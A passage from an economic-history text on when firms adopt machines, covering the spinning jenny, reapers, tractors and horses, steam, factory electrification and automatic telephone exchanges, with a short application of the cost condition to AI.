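ψ_k/ψ_ℓ ≥ r/w.

Here ψ_k is how much of the task one machine does in a day, ψ_ℓ is how much one worker does, r is the daily cost of the machine and w is the daily wage. A machine can therefore replace a faster worker if it is cheap enough. Since every firm faces roughly the same r and w, firms first automate the tasks where machines are most productive relative to workers.

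The yearly cost of using a machine depends on its purchase price, the interest rate and how fast the machine wears out. In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (2007), the economic historian Robert Allen calculates this cost by multiplying the price by the sum of the interest rate and the rate of wear. If both rates are 5 per cent, a $1,000 machine costs $100 a year, plus any fuel and repairs.

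Suppose a worker threshes 10 bushels of wheat a day for $1, or 10 cents a bushel. A machine that needs no operator threshes 60 bushels a day for $7, or 11.7 cents a bushel (the numbers are invented). The machine is six times as productive but seven times as expensive, so the farmer keeps the worker. If the wage rises to $1.25, the worker costs 12.5 cents a bushel and the machine still costs 11.7, so the farmer switches to the machine even though it is no more productive than before.

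A wage rise across the whole economy has a weaker effect, because it also makes machines more expensive to build. Allen assumes that labour and materials each make up half the cost of capital goods. On that assumption, a 25 per cent rise in all wages makes the machine about 12 per cent more expensive, or 13 cents a bushel, and the farmer keeps the worker after all. Wages would have to rise by 36 per cent for the farmer to switch to the machine, compared with 17 per cent if the machine's price stayed the same.

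Jones and Tonetti point out that if firms switch as soon as the two costs are equal, switching does not by itself raise productivity. At a wage of $1.17, the farmer pays 11.7 cents a bushel either way. The gain comes later, if the machine improves faster than the worker would have. They also assume that firms never go back to using labour, although the condition allows it. Allen mentions a Chinese hemp-spinning machine, invented in the thirteenth century, that was never widely adopted and fell out of use.

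### The spinning jenny

A woman using a spinning wheel drew out and twisted one thread at a time. The spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves developed in Lancashire in the 1760s, used a single wheel to turn a whole row of spindles. A household jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings, compared with a shilling or less for a spinning wheel. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies by 1788. A French official obtained a jenny from Lancashire in 1771 and the government promoted it, but France had only about 900 in 1790, almost all in state-aided factories. Allen knows of no evidence that anyone in India considered using a jenny.

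Allen argues that the spinning jenny was worth buying only in Britain. It cost about 134 days of a full-time spinner's wages in England but 311 days in France. The jenny still needed a spinner but saved some of her labour, and Allen calculated the rate of return at which those savings would repay its price over ten years. In his central case, a woman spins for the equivalent of 100 full days a year and the jenny triples her output per hour, so she can produce the same yarn in 33 days and save 67. After the cost of repairs, the jenny returns 38 per cent a year in England, 2.5 per cent in France and −5.2 per cent in India. Other investments at the time returned about 15 per cent. The Indian figure is the least certain, because Allen had to estimate both the price of a jenny and women's wages there.

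He also uses this calculation to explain where the jenny was invented. He estimates that it cost at most £500 to develop, including about three years of Hargreaves's time. An inventor would have had little reason to spend that money in a country where nobody would use the machine.

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, object that Allen's spinner buys an expensive machine but leaves it idle for most of the year. They assume instead that she keeps working 100 days and produces three times as much yarn. Her extra output is then worth 200 days of work on the old wheel, which makes the jenny profitable in both countries. The table compares the two calculations for the central case. Its last column, calculated from Allen's prices and wages, shows how much yarn a spinner had to sell each year to earn a 15 per cent return on the jenny.

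| Country | Return if output stays the same (Allen) | Return if hours stay the same (Gragnolati and colleagues) | Yarn needed for a 15% return, in days of work on a wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 38% | 139% | 60 |
| France | 2.5% | 54% | 140 |

Allen assumes a spinner sells 100 days' worth of yarn, which is enough to make a jenny profitable in England but not in France. In the other calculation, the spinner sells 300 days' worth, which is enough in both countries. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a French spinner could and would sell at least 40 per cent more yarn after buying a jenny.

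In his reply, *The Spinning Jenny* (2011), Allen notes that the return is still much higher in England. He also argues that spinners probably worked until they had earned what they needed, so a woman with a jenny would have worked fewer days. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that women bought jennies to earn more. The calculation by Gragnolati and colleagues also has a weakness, because it values the extra yarn at what it cost to spin on a wheel. That is reasonable for the first woman in a village to buy a jenny, but the price of yarn would fall once most of her neighbours had one.

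*The Spinning Jenny and the Guillotine* (Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese) proposes that sales explain the difference. A jenny was profitable only if the spinner could sell enough additional yarn to cover its price, and for some time England was the only country where sales were large enough. This explanation adds market size to Allen's point about relative prices, which still matter because a spinner has to sell more yarn when capital is expensive.

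### Were English spinners well paid?

Another objection is that Allen's wage figures are too high. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected 2,554 observations of spinners' pay in Britain from the late sixteenth to the early nineteenth century. Employers usually paid by the pound of yarn, so many of the daily wages are estimates based on piece rates and how much a spinner could produce. Most spinners earned about 3 or 4 pence a day, compared with the 6¼ pence in Allen's jenny calculation and the 8 pence he gives elsewhere for full-time work. Allen relied heavily on outside commentators, and pay in account books was about a third lower than such commentators claimed for similar workers.

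Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, answers that the records do not show how many hours the women worked. Daily pay in the 1750s ranged from 0.2 to 16 pence, which he attributes partly to differences in hours. He had always assumed that a typical spinner worked 40 per cent of full time, and 40 per cent of 8 pence is 3.2 pence, close to what Humphries and Schneider found. He also objects that much of their evidence on output comes from spinning schools and charity schemes, which took in people who could not yet spin or could not support themselves.

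In *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider reply with more than 1,500 new observations and argue that many spinners worked full days whenever they could get fibre. They say workhouse spinners were part of the normal workforce, since commercial producers also gave them work. They add that a merchant who paid by the pound had no reason to care how long the work took. The cost that would have encouraged him to mechanize was the piece rate, which slowly fell relative to the cost of living.

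The argument about hours matters less for profitability than it seems, because daily pay and days worked enter Allen's formula only as their product, a spinner's yearly earnings on her wheel. If she earned 3.5 pence a day, the jenny would return 12 per cent if she worked 100 days a year, slightly too little to be worthwhile, and 59 per cent if she worked 250. Low daily pay therefore does not disprove Allen's result for England if spinners worked most of the year.

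Humphries and Schneider's wage evidence is more damaging to Allen's explanation of when the spinning jenny appeared. In 2015, Allen argued that spinners' pay had risen steeply and that this had made machines profitable. Humphries and Schneider find that it rose by only about 0.3 per cent a year, with no surge before the 1760s. They note that Allen has since dropped his highest figure, 12 pence a day. Allen's comparison with France relies on one English traveller, Arthur Young, for wages in both countries, and Humphries and Schneider say that defending it would require records of what French spinners were paid.

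Humphries has also suggested that owners built factories to employ women and children, at lower wages, under supervision. Allen agrees that this helps explain the power loom, which let women replace better-paid male weavers. But women worked both the spinning wheel and the jenny, so low pay for women made the jenny less attractive. Low wages for one group can therefore encourage or discourage the use of a machine, depending on whose work it replaces.

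### The price of fuel

Allen's explanation of British industrialization includes cheap energy as well as high wages. Fuel is part of a machine's running cost, so cheap coal makes an engine profitable at a lower wage. Two employers who pay the same wages and can buy the same engine may therefore make different decisions because one is closer to a coal mine.

The price of fuel also affects the choice between two machines. A water wheel burns no fuel, but it needs a suitable river and often a dam. Suppose a wheel and its dam cost £100 a year, while a steam engine of equal power costs £60 a year and burns 50 tons of coal (again, the numbers are invented). Steam is cheaper when coal costs less than 16 shillings a ton. The wage hardly matters, because neither machine needs much labour. Switching from water to steam also leaves the automated share of tasks unchanged, since capital already did the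 task.

### Why did farmers wait for the reaper?

American inventors patented mechanical reapers in 1833 and 1834, but farmers did not buy many until the mid-1850s. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, historians traditionally attributed the surge in sales to the Crimean War, which limited Russian grain exports and raised the price of wheat. In the 1960s, the economist Paul David proposed that most farms had previously been too small for a reaper to be worth buying.

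A reaper costs about the same each year whether it cuts ten acres or a hundred, but the wages it saves increase with the acreage. It is therefore worth buying only above a threshold:

threshold acreage = yearly cost of the reaper / (days of labour saved per acre × daily wage).

For example, if a reaper costs $20 a year and saves half a day of labour per acre, a farmer who pays $1 a day needs 40 acres of grain to break even. At $1.25 a day, he needs only 32. A farmer with 35 acres would buy a reaper after the wage rise, even if its price and performance had not changed.

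David argued that the average farm's grain acreage rose as production shifted to the Midwest, where farms were larger, while the threshold fell as wages there rose relative to the price of reapers. He estimated that the average farm's grain acreage was about 21 acres below the threshold in 1849–53, but only about 5 acres below it in the next few years. Many farms were larger than average, so a large number could have crossed the threshold even though the average farm had not.

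The calculation assumes that each farmer bought a reaper for his own use. If two neighbours with 20 acres each could share one, they would reach the 40-acre threshold together. Farm size would matter even less if some farmers sold reaping services. The historian Alan Olmstead criticized David's assumptions, including the assumption that farmers did not share reapers, and returned to the dispute in *The Diffusion of the Reaper*. He had also revised some of the numbers behind the threshold, but considered that the least important of his three main objections.

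Another assumption was that reapers had not improved much before farmers bought them in large numbers. If early reapers often broke down or cut badly, farmers may have waited for a better machine, and higher wages would explain less of the surge. The adoption condition does not settle how much each factor mattered, because better reapers, higher wages and larger farms would all have increased sales.

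### What happened when workers left?

The effect of labour costs is easier to test when workers become scarce for reasons unrelated to machinery. In 1927, the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross set up refugee camps, but white landowners effectively controlled many of them. Guards forced black workers to repair levees and beat some of those who tried to leave. Landowners tried to bring their workers back to the plantations, but many black families left for Chicago and other northern cities.

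In *When the Levee Breaks*, Hornbeck and Naidu (2013) used this migration to study how landowners respond to losing cheap labour. They used census data from 1900 to 1970 to compare flooded counties with unflooded ones in the same state that had been similar before 1927. The black population of the flooded counties fell immediately and stayed lower. Over time, farms there became larger and used more capital relative to those in the comparison counties.

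The flood could have changed farming in other ways, for example by destroying old equipment or altering the soil. Hornbeck and Naidu find such direct damage a weaker explanation for their results. The results also hold when they account for distance from the Mississippi, the suitability of the land for cotton and corn, the importance of plantations and later government spending. They also looked at counties near other large southern rivers that did not flood. These counties had followed similar trends before 1927 but showed little of the later change in population or farming.

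Landowners could respond with existing technology. Tractors could replace mules in planting and cultivating cotton, and cut the labour needed by about 30 per cent, but southern planters rarely used them. Wages were low, and planters often kept workers on yearly contracts to make sure they had enough people to pick cotton by hand at harvest. A tractor that saved labour in spring was then worth little, because the planter still had to support the same families until autumn. The relevant w in the adoption condition is the money an employer saves, which can be much less than the normal wage for the hours a machine replaces.

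Mechanization did not necessarily make the landowners better off. Land values in the flooded counties did not rise with it, and landowners had tried hard to keep their workers. The condition predicts this if machines became the cheaper choice only because labour had become scarcer. The flood is good evidence that losing workers can lead employers to adopt machines that already exist. It is weaker evidence that high wages cause people to invent new ones, which is the more ambitious part of Allen's argument.

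### Applying the condition to AI

With AI, the cost to compare with a wage is the cost of a completed task. This includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking the results. Suppose that each attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p, that a person spends h hours checking it, and that the person would need T hours to do the task alone. If the checker notices every failure and the firm tries again until the AI succeeds, a completed task costs on average

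(a + h·w)/p,

where w is now the hourly wage. This is cheaper than paying the person to do the task when a is less than w·(p·T − h).

For example, suppose a programming task takes an engineer two hours at $40 an hour, or $80 in total. An AI attempt costs $5 and works half the time, and the engineer needs 30 minutes to check it. A completed task then costs (5 + 20)/0.5 = $50, so the firm saves $30. If checking takes an hour, the cost rises to $90, and it is cheaper to have the engineer do the work. Even free AI would then save nothing, because checking alone would cost $80 per completed task. A higher wage would not help either, since it would raise the cost of checking as much as the cost of doing the work. Only more reliable AI or quicker checking would make automation worthwhile.

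Cheaper computing therefore does not guarantee that a completed task will cost less. An AI system may use more computing on each attempt to succeed more often, which raises both a and p. The cost of repeating last year's best result could fall while the cost of the best result available rises. Anyone measuring whether AI is getting cheaper relative to labour has to hold the task and the required quality constant, and include the cost of checking.

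Some AI systems have a threshold like the reaper's. If connecting a system to a firm's records and training its staff costs $60,000 a year, and each task saves $30, the firm needs 2,000 tasks a year to break even. A small firm may not have that many. A supplier that sells the same system to many firms can spread some of this cost among them, as farmers could by sharing a reaper. But each firm still has to pay for the work specific to its business.

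Salaries today can have the same effect as the yearly contracts on cotton plantations. If AI saves a salaried employee five hours a week but her employer still needs her for the rest of her job, the wage bill does not fall. The employer gains only if the employee can do something useful with those hours, or if the firm can reorganize the work so that it needs fewer people.

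## How did tractors replace farm horses?

American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors took over most of their work, one task at a time. As with the switch from water wheels to steam engines, one kind of capital replaced another and the automated share did not change. But horses, like workers, did many different jobs and lost them to machines at different times, so their history is a useful comparison for human work.

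The table below shows the change by decade. The number of animals in 1910 comes from White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, and the numbers for 1920 to 1950 come from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a US Department of Agriculture report. The other figures come from *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001), which estimated how much pulling power animals and tractors could supply.

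| Year | Horses and mules, millions | Animal power, million horsepower | Tractor power, million horsepower | Farms with a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | over 24 | 19.5 | close to zero | close to zero |
| 1920 | 26 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 4% |
| 1930 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 14% |
| 1940 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 23% |
| 1950 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 47% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 72% (1959) |

Farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026), which cites the Department of Agriculture. The number reached about one million in 1929, then grew more slowly during the Depression.

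In 1940, only 23 per cent of farms had a tractor, but tractors supplied 65 per cent of the pulling power. Animal power declined faster over time, falling by about 2 per cent a year in the 1920s and 1930s, 5.5 per cent in the 1940s and 9 per cent in the 1950s.

### When machines needed more horses

Earlier farm machines had created work for horses. The mechanical reaper, for example, needed horses to pull it, while a man reaping wheat with a sickle needed none. By 1900, horses and mules also pulled ploughs, harrows, planters, cultivators and mowers, and the first combines needed large teams. Steam engines drove threshing machines, but steam tractors weighed more than 30,000 pounds, sank into wet soil and could explode, so few farmers used them in the field. White notes that animal power was growing much faster than steam power.

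Horses and farm machinery were complements, since a farmer who bought a reaper had more work for his team. Demand for horses also grew because farmers kept adding cropland until about 1920. The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918.

Farmers could substitute tractors for horses more easily because they could keep using their existing machinery. Ford's Fordson, the first successful small tractor, appeared in 1917 and could pull the ploughs, harrows and combines they already had.

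### Ploughing first, cultivating later

The first petrol tractors, on sale from 1902, were almost as heavy as steam tractors. They could plough, harrow and power stationary machines with a belt. The Fordson was much lighter and cheaper, but it sat too low to pass through a field of growing corn or cotton without damaging the plants. Farmers had to cultivate these row crops up to six times a season, breaking up the soil between the rows to kill weeds, and they continued to use horses for this.

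Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, cites a 1922 estimate that the ordinary tractor could do 77 per cent of field operations for common grains but only 38 per cent for row crops. The share of horses it could replace was smaller still. By the same estimate, a corn farmer could run the whole farm with five or six horses and no tractor, but needed four to six horses for the work a tractor could not do. A tractor that did more than a third of the work might therefore save him one horse or none. On wheat farms, ploughing took about 60 per cent of the year's pulling power, and farmers often kept one or two extra horses for that season, so even a tractor that could only plough reduced the number of horses they needed.

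Several inventions let tractors do more of the work that horses had done. In 1922 International Harvester began offering the power take-off, a rotating shaft that let the engine drive a towed machine directly, which was especially useful for harvesting. In the mid-1920s the company introduced the Farmall, a general-purpose tractor that stood high enough to cultivate row crops. Rubber tyres, available from 1932, made tractors faster and suitable for hauling, another job that had kept horses on farms. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

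Gross tested whether this sequence explains where tractors spread, using data on about 1,000 Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor grew by 0.4 percentage points more for each additional percentage point of farmland under wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s, after the Farmall and its imitators had arrived, the pattern reversed. The results hold when he accounts for farm size, credit, climate and government aid. The age of the tractors also fits the explanation. In 1940, farms in wheat counties were more likely to have a model from before 1930, and farms in corn counties were more likely to have one from after 1935.

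For years, many farmers kept horses or mules alongside their tractors. In 1940, about four fifths of the farms with a tractor still had them. Csorba reports that by 1956, about two thirds of the farms using horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year. The animals still pulled the planters on about 12 per cent of the land sown with corn and cotton planters, but they pulled the cultivators on only 6 per cent of the land worked with cultivators. Farmers had replaced them first on the heaviest machines, which needed several animals, and kept them longest for light, occasional jobs on small farms.

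### Why did it take forty years?

Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that the slow adoption of tractors can be explained without the obstacles economists have often looked for, such as poor access to credit. In their model, farmers can rent any amount of land, labour, horse power or tractor power, and always choose the cheapest combination. The model uses actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960 to calculate how many tractors farmers would have wanted each year, and the result closely follows the number they had.

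Improvements in tractors and changes in farm wages account for most of the delay. After inflation, the average tractor cost about as much in the early 1950s as in 1920, but it was much better. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated from the prices and technical features of almost every model sold that tractor quality more than doubled. Wages mattered because horses needed more human labour than tractors did. Real farm wages hardly changed between 1910 and 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled in the 1940s, when tractors spread fastest. With wages held at their 1910 level, their economic model would predict about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s. The shortfall would be much larger if quality were held at its 1910 level instead.

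The model also depends on how easily tractors could replace horses. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 5.5 between the two, while Jones and Tonetti use values below 1 between tasks. The much higher estimate makes sense because horses and tractors are alternative ways to do the same task.

The model's close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some parameters to match the numbers of horses and tractors relative to output in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted productivity every year to match actual farm output. Only the path between those dates tests the model, and after 1940 the model predicts a steeper fall in horse numbers than occurred. The model shows that adoption could have been slow without obstacles, but it does not rule out that obstacles slowed it.

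Olmstead and Rhode put more weight on farm size and on how local markets for land, horses and tractor services adapted. Many farmers bought or rented more land after they got a tractor. In a 1916 Illinois survey, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had added land, 120 acres on average. Others ploughed for their neighbours for a fee. Earlier studies had treated farm size as fixed when they applied the reaper's threshold calculation to tractors.

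Olmstead and Rhode therefore estimated the two effects together, using data for 48 states between 1920 and 1959. A 10 per cent increase in cropland per farm raised the odds that a farm had a tractor by about 8 per cent, and tractors in turn made farms larger. But the growth of farms accounts for only about 8 per cent of the rise in those odds over the period. Cheaper tractors and fuel relative to wages account for another 22 per cent, although this estimate is imprecise. Most of the rise is a change over time that neither farm size nor these prices explain, which would include the effects of better tractors and the spread of information about them.

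On this evidence, better tractors could be the largest factor in both studies, so the two are closer than they first appear. They disagree more clearly about horses. Olmstead and Rhode argue that tractors made horses cheaper to buy and feed, which made it easier for other farmers to keep using horses. In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, holding horse prices at their 1910 level hardly changes the number of tractors, because the purchase price was a small part of the cost of using a horse. As they describe it, this test changes only the price of the horse, so it does not show how much cheaper feed mattered.

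Gross objects that Manuelli and Seshadri use one measure of tractor quality for the whole country. A Fordson was a good machine on a wheat farm, but it could not cultivate corn. In the adoption condition, its productivity at that task was close to zero, and no price cut or plausible rise in wages would have made up for that. He calculates that if early tractors had spread as quickly in corn areas as in wheat areas, the Midwest would have had about 26 per cent more farms with tractors in 1930. The national average therefore combines fast adoption where tractors could do the work with almost no adoption elsewhere.

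### The price of a horse fell early

Horse prices fell long before farmers could do without horses entirely. After inflation, a mature horse in 1925 was worth less than half as much as in 1915. Only 7 per cent of farms had tractors by then, and the Farmall had barely reached the market.

Farm horses also declined because crop prices collapsed after the First World War and cars and trucks were replacing horses in towns. The number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, which removed a large group of buyers.

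Tractors could lower the price of horses without taking over all of their work. Suppose a farmer needs six horses to plough but only four for his other work. If a tractor takes over the ploughing, he can sell two horses. When many farmers do this, the price of horses falls, even though every farm still needs some. The horses' remaining work would have become more valuable if cheaper ploughing had led farmers to plant much more land, since the extra land would have needed cultivating. But the area of cropland harvested stopped growing around 1920.

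A horse's price also depends on the work that buyers expect it to do for the rest of its life, and breeders reacted quickly when those expectations fell. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a mature horse with the cost of raising one. They call this ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, the ratio of an asset's market price to its replacement cost. A lasting 10 per cent fall in Dobbin's q reduced the number of foals relative to adult animals by 7 to 9 per cent. By the mid-1920s, the leading breeding states typically had less than a third as many registered stallions and donkey sires as ten years before. Horses still supplied most of the existing farm power at that time, but they made up only 15 to 30 per cent of investment in new farm power.

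The average age of working animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935 as breeders stopped replacing them. Cheap horses also helped to delay the adoption of tractors in the South. Although only 1.3 per cent of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had a tractor in 1925, the price of horses there had already halved since 1920, before adjusting for inflation. Some Californian tractor dealers shipped the horses they took in part exchange to southern buyers.

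Farms therefore kept horses for the last tasks that needed them, even as the price of horses fell. That price reflected the work a horse was expected to do in later years as well as its current work, whereas a wage pays only for current work. The price of a horse is more like the value of long training. If people expect machines to take over a profession in ten years, fewer may train for it today, even while those already in it remain fully employed and well paid.

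### Land and labour

Horses also took up land. A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. At the peak in 1915, American farmers used 93 million acres to feed horses and mules, 79 million of them for animals on farms. By 1960, farmers used 5 million acres for feed and had also freed most of the 80 million acres of pasture that farm horses and mules had used. Olmstead and Rhode think the additional food and livestock from this land almost certainly lowered farm prices and contributed to the agricultural troubles of the 1920s and 1930s.

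Much of the labour that tractors saved had gone into looking after horses and mules. The Department of Agriculture estimated that tractors saved 1.7 billion hours of work in 1944 compared with 1917–21, and 45 per cent of this was time spent caring for the animals. Tasks such as feeding and grooming disappeared with the animals instead of passing to machines, so a count of the tasks that machines do would miss this saving.

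Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors saved at least 3.4 billion hours of labor a year, the work of about 1.7 million people. That was more than a quarter of the fall in farm employment since 1910.

### Are workers like horses?

In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, the economist Wassily Leontief (1983) predicted that people would become less important in production, as horses had in farming until tractors replaced them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay that applies the comparison to AI, reports that he had already made it in 1966. The essay notes that his warning seemed to be coming true in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10 per cent after rising from one business cycle to the next, but that the upward trend then ended.

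The main reply is that people, unlike horses, can move to new tasks, own assets and vote. The number of farm workers fell from 11.7 million in 1910 to 6 million in 1960, and many of those who left found jobs in factories and services. Real farm wages doubled in the 1940s, when farms were losing workers rapidly, because farmers had to compete with other employers. Horses had few other uses, and motor vehicles were taking over most of those. Their one lasting new role was recreation. The country had about 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, more than its farms had in 1960, but almost all of them were kept for pleasure.

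This is a strong reply to Leontief for the twentieth century, because the same machine displaced both horses and people, with very different results. The reply holds only while people do some jobs better or more cheaply than machines, a condition it shares with Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. In a comment under the essay, its author notes that early tractors could also replace horses only in narrow tasks, so AI's present limits do not rule out complete replacement later. The history of tractors shows that such limits can disappear, but we can't infer from it whether AI's will.

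Owning assets also protects people. When tractors made horses less useful, any gain went to people, including the farmers who bought the tractors. A person who owns shares or land can likewise gain from automation even if her wage falls. But owning assets helps people only in proportion to what they own, and many workers have little income apart from their pay.

Voters can spread the gains more widely through taxes and public spending. Low farm prices between the wars added to the pressure for government farm programmes, which farmers received. The Horse Association of America defended horses by campaigning against the tractor, but failed to stop it. Political power and property can protect people's incomes, but neither makes their work more productive. Leontief's prediction was about people's role in production, so it could still come true in a country where everyone lived well on dividends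 and public benefits.

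## Why did steam, electricity and automatic telephone exchanges take decades to matter?

American farmers took about forty years to replace their horses with tractors, largely because early tractors could do only part of the work. Steam engines, electric motors and automatic telephone exchanges also took decades to have much effect, partly for two other reasons. A new technology usually starts as a tiny part of the economy, so even rapid improvement adds little to total growth. Firms may also have to reorganize the rest of their work before they benefit from the technology.

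### The arithmetic of a small share

A technology's contribution to growth is roughly its share of costs multiplied by its rate of improvement. If a technology makes up 2 per cent of an economy's costs and becomes 10 per cent more productive in a year, it raises total output by only about 0.2 per cent.

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used this kind of growth accounting to measure how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. He added two effects, the growing amount of steam power per worker and the falling cost of that power. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and income from steam engines made up 2.2 per cent of national income. The first effect was 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 after inflation,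 which saved £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP, on the 9.66 million horsepower in use by 1910. Spread over 40 years, that saving added about 0.05 points a year, bringing steam's total contribution to 0.14 points a year.

The table gives his results for each period. The last three columns are in percentage points of growth a year.

| Period | Growth of steam horsepower per worker, % a year | Steam engines' share of income | Contribution of steam engines | Contribution of railways | Total |
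|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 4.3 | 0.1% | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 3.9 | 0.4% | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 4.2 | 0.5% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 5.2 | 1.2% | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 3.9 | 2.2% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam power per worker grew slightly faster in the late eighteenth century than after 1870, but in the earlier period it added almost nothing to output per worker because so little steam power was in use. Calculations from Crafts's figures for the whole economy put growth in output per worker at about 0.4 per cent a year between 1780 and 1831 and about 1.2 per cent between 1831 and 1873. Steam accounts for less than a twentieth of the growth in the first period and about a quarter in the second.

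James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but steam made its largest contribution 80 to 100 years later. In 1830, steam engines were still only about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital stock and supplied no more power than water wheels. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do the work that a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century did with 5 pounds. High pressure required stronger boilers, and textile mills could not use it profitably until the early 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power.

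These figures do not show how much slower Britain would have grown without steam. They also leave out indirect benefits, such as any help better engines gave in concentrating production in large factories. Crafts considers such benefits negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. He thinks they may have been much larger afterwards. If so, even more of steam's effect came in the second half of the century than these figures show.

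The same arithmetic helps explain why growth was slow during the industrial revolution. In earlier estimates, British TFP growth jumped to 1.3 per cent a year in 1800–1830. Crafts and the economic historian Knick Harley argued that the change was much more gradual, and Crafts put TFP growth at only 0.3 per cent a year for 1780–1831. In their view, cotton and iron advanced rapidly while productivity in much of the economy, including most services, hardly improved. An industry that makes up 5 per cent of output and improves by 3 per cent a year adds only 0.15 percentage points to overall growth.

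A small share of income limits a technology's effect on growth less if the technology improves very quickly. In the United States between 1974 and 1990, computers, software and telecommunications equipment earned 3.3 per cent of business income, about the same share as British steam engines and railways together in 1850–70. Yet they added 0.68 percentage points to yearly growth, compared with steam's 0.38. Just under 0.2 points of that difference comes from the way American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but the amount of computing equipment also grew much faster than steam power.

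### Factories built around a shaft

In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how many machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers replaced this system. They first used electricity to drive machinery in about 1883, usually by putting a motor in the steam engine's place and keeping the shafts and belts. In some textile mills, one motor drove more than a thousand looms. During the 1890s, some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. A few put a separate motor on every machine. This arrangement, known as unit drive, did not become the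 most common method until the 1920s.

Electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. David (1990) remarks that an observer in 1900 might have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Dynamos were not yet everywhere, since only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting in 1899.

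Cheaper power could not have raised productivity much, because fuel or purchased electricity made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product. Giving each group of machines its own motor typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, which saved less than 1 per cent of total costs. By contrast, an engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 said that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports probably came from the more enthusiastic users, but even a much smaller gain in output would have been worth more than the savings on coal.

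Most of the gain came from rearranging the factory. With unit drive, manufacturers could place machines in the order the work passed through them. Removing the shafts and belts improved the light and let overhead cranes move materials anywhere in the building. A breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole room.

Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, like the earlier switch from water to steam, did not change the share of tasks that were automated, but rearranging the factory changed which tasks people did. Cranes took over lifting and carrying that people had done by hand, and nobody had to tighten belts or fill thousands of oilers any more.

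Factories took time to adopt electric motors because machine-tool makers had to redesign their products to carry them. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range. Factory owners were also reluctant to scrap buildings and equipment that still worked. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) consider this reluctance the main reason adoption was slow before the 1920s, when high investment gave many firms the chance to build new plants around electricity.

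David and Wright find that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause, though electricity was probably not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years before, so employers had more reason to use labour efficiently. Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading. David and Wright argue that these changes reinforced one another, which makes it hard to say how much of the surge electricity would have produced alone.

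### Why was one telephone task so hard to automate?

A telephone operator connected a call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. This looks like a single task that a machine could take over, and in 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine to do it. Yet AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, installed its first dial telephones only in 1919. Dial service had reached 32 per cent of its network by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and the company finished converting its network in 1978.

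*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes part of the delay to the other work that depended on operators. Besides connecting calls, operators helped callers who did not know a number, dealt with faults and emergencies, timed calls, and wrote the tickets clerks used to prepare bills. Strowger's switch did none of this, so AT&T had to find another way to do each task. It also had to rewire its exchanges, replace customers' telephones and directories, and teach the public to dial. Regulators had to approve any price change.

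Even telephone numbers were a problem, because callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial had only digits. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the beginning of the exchange's name.

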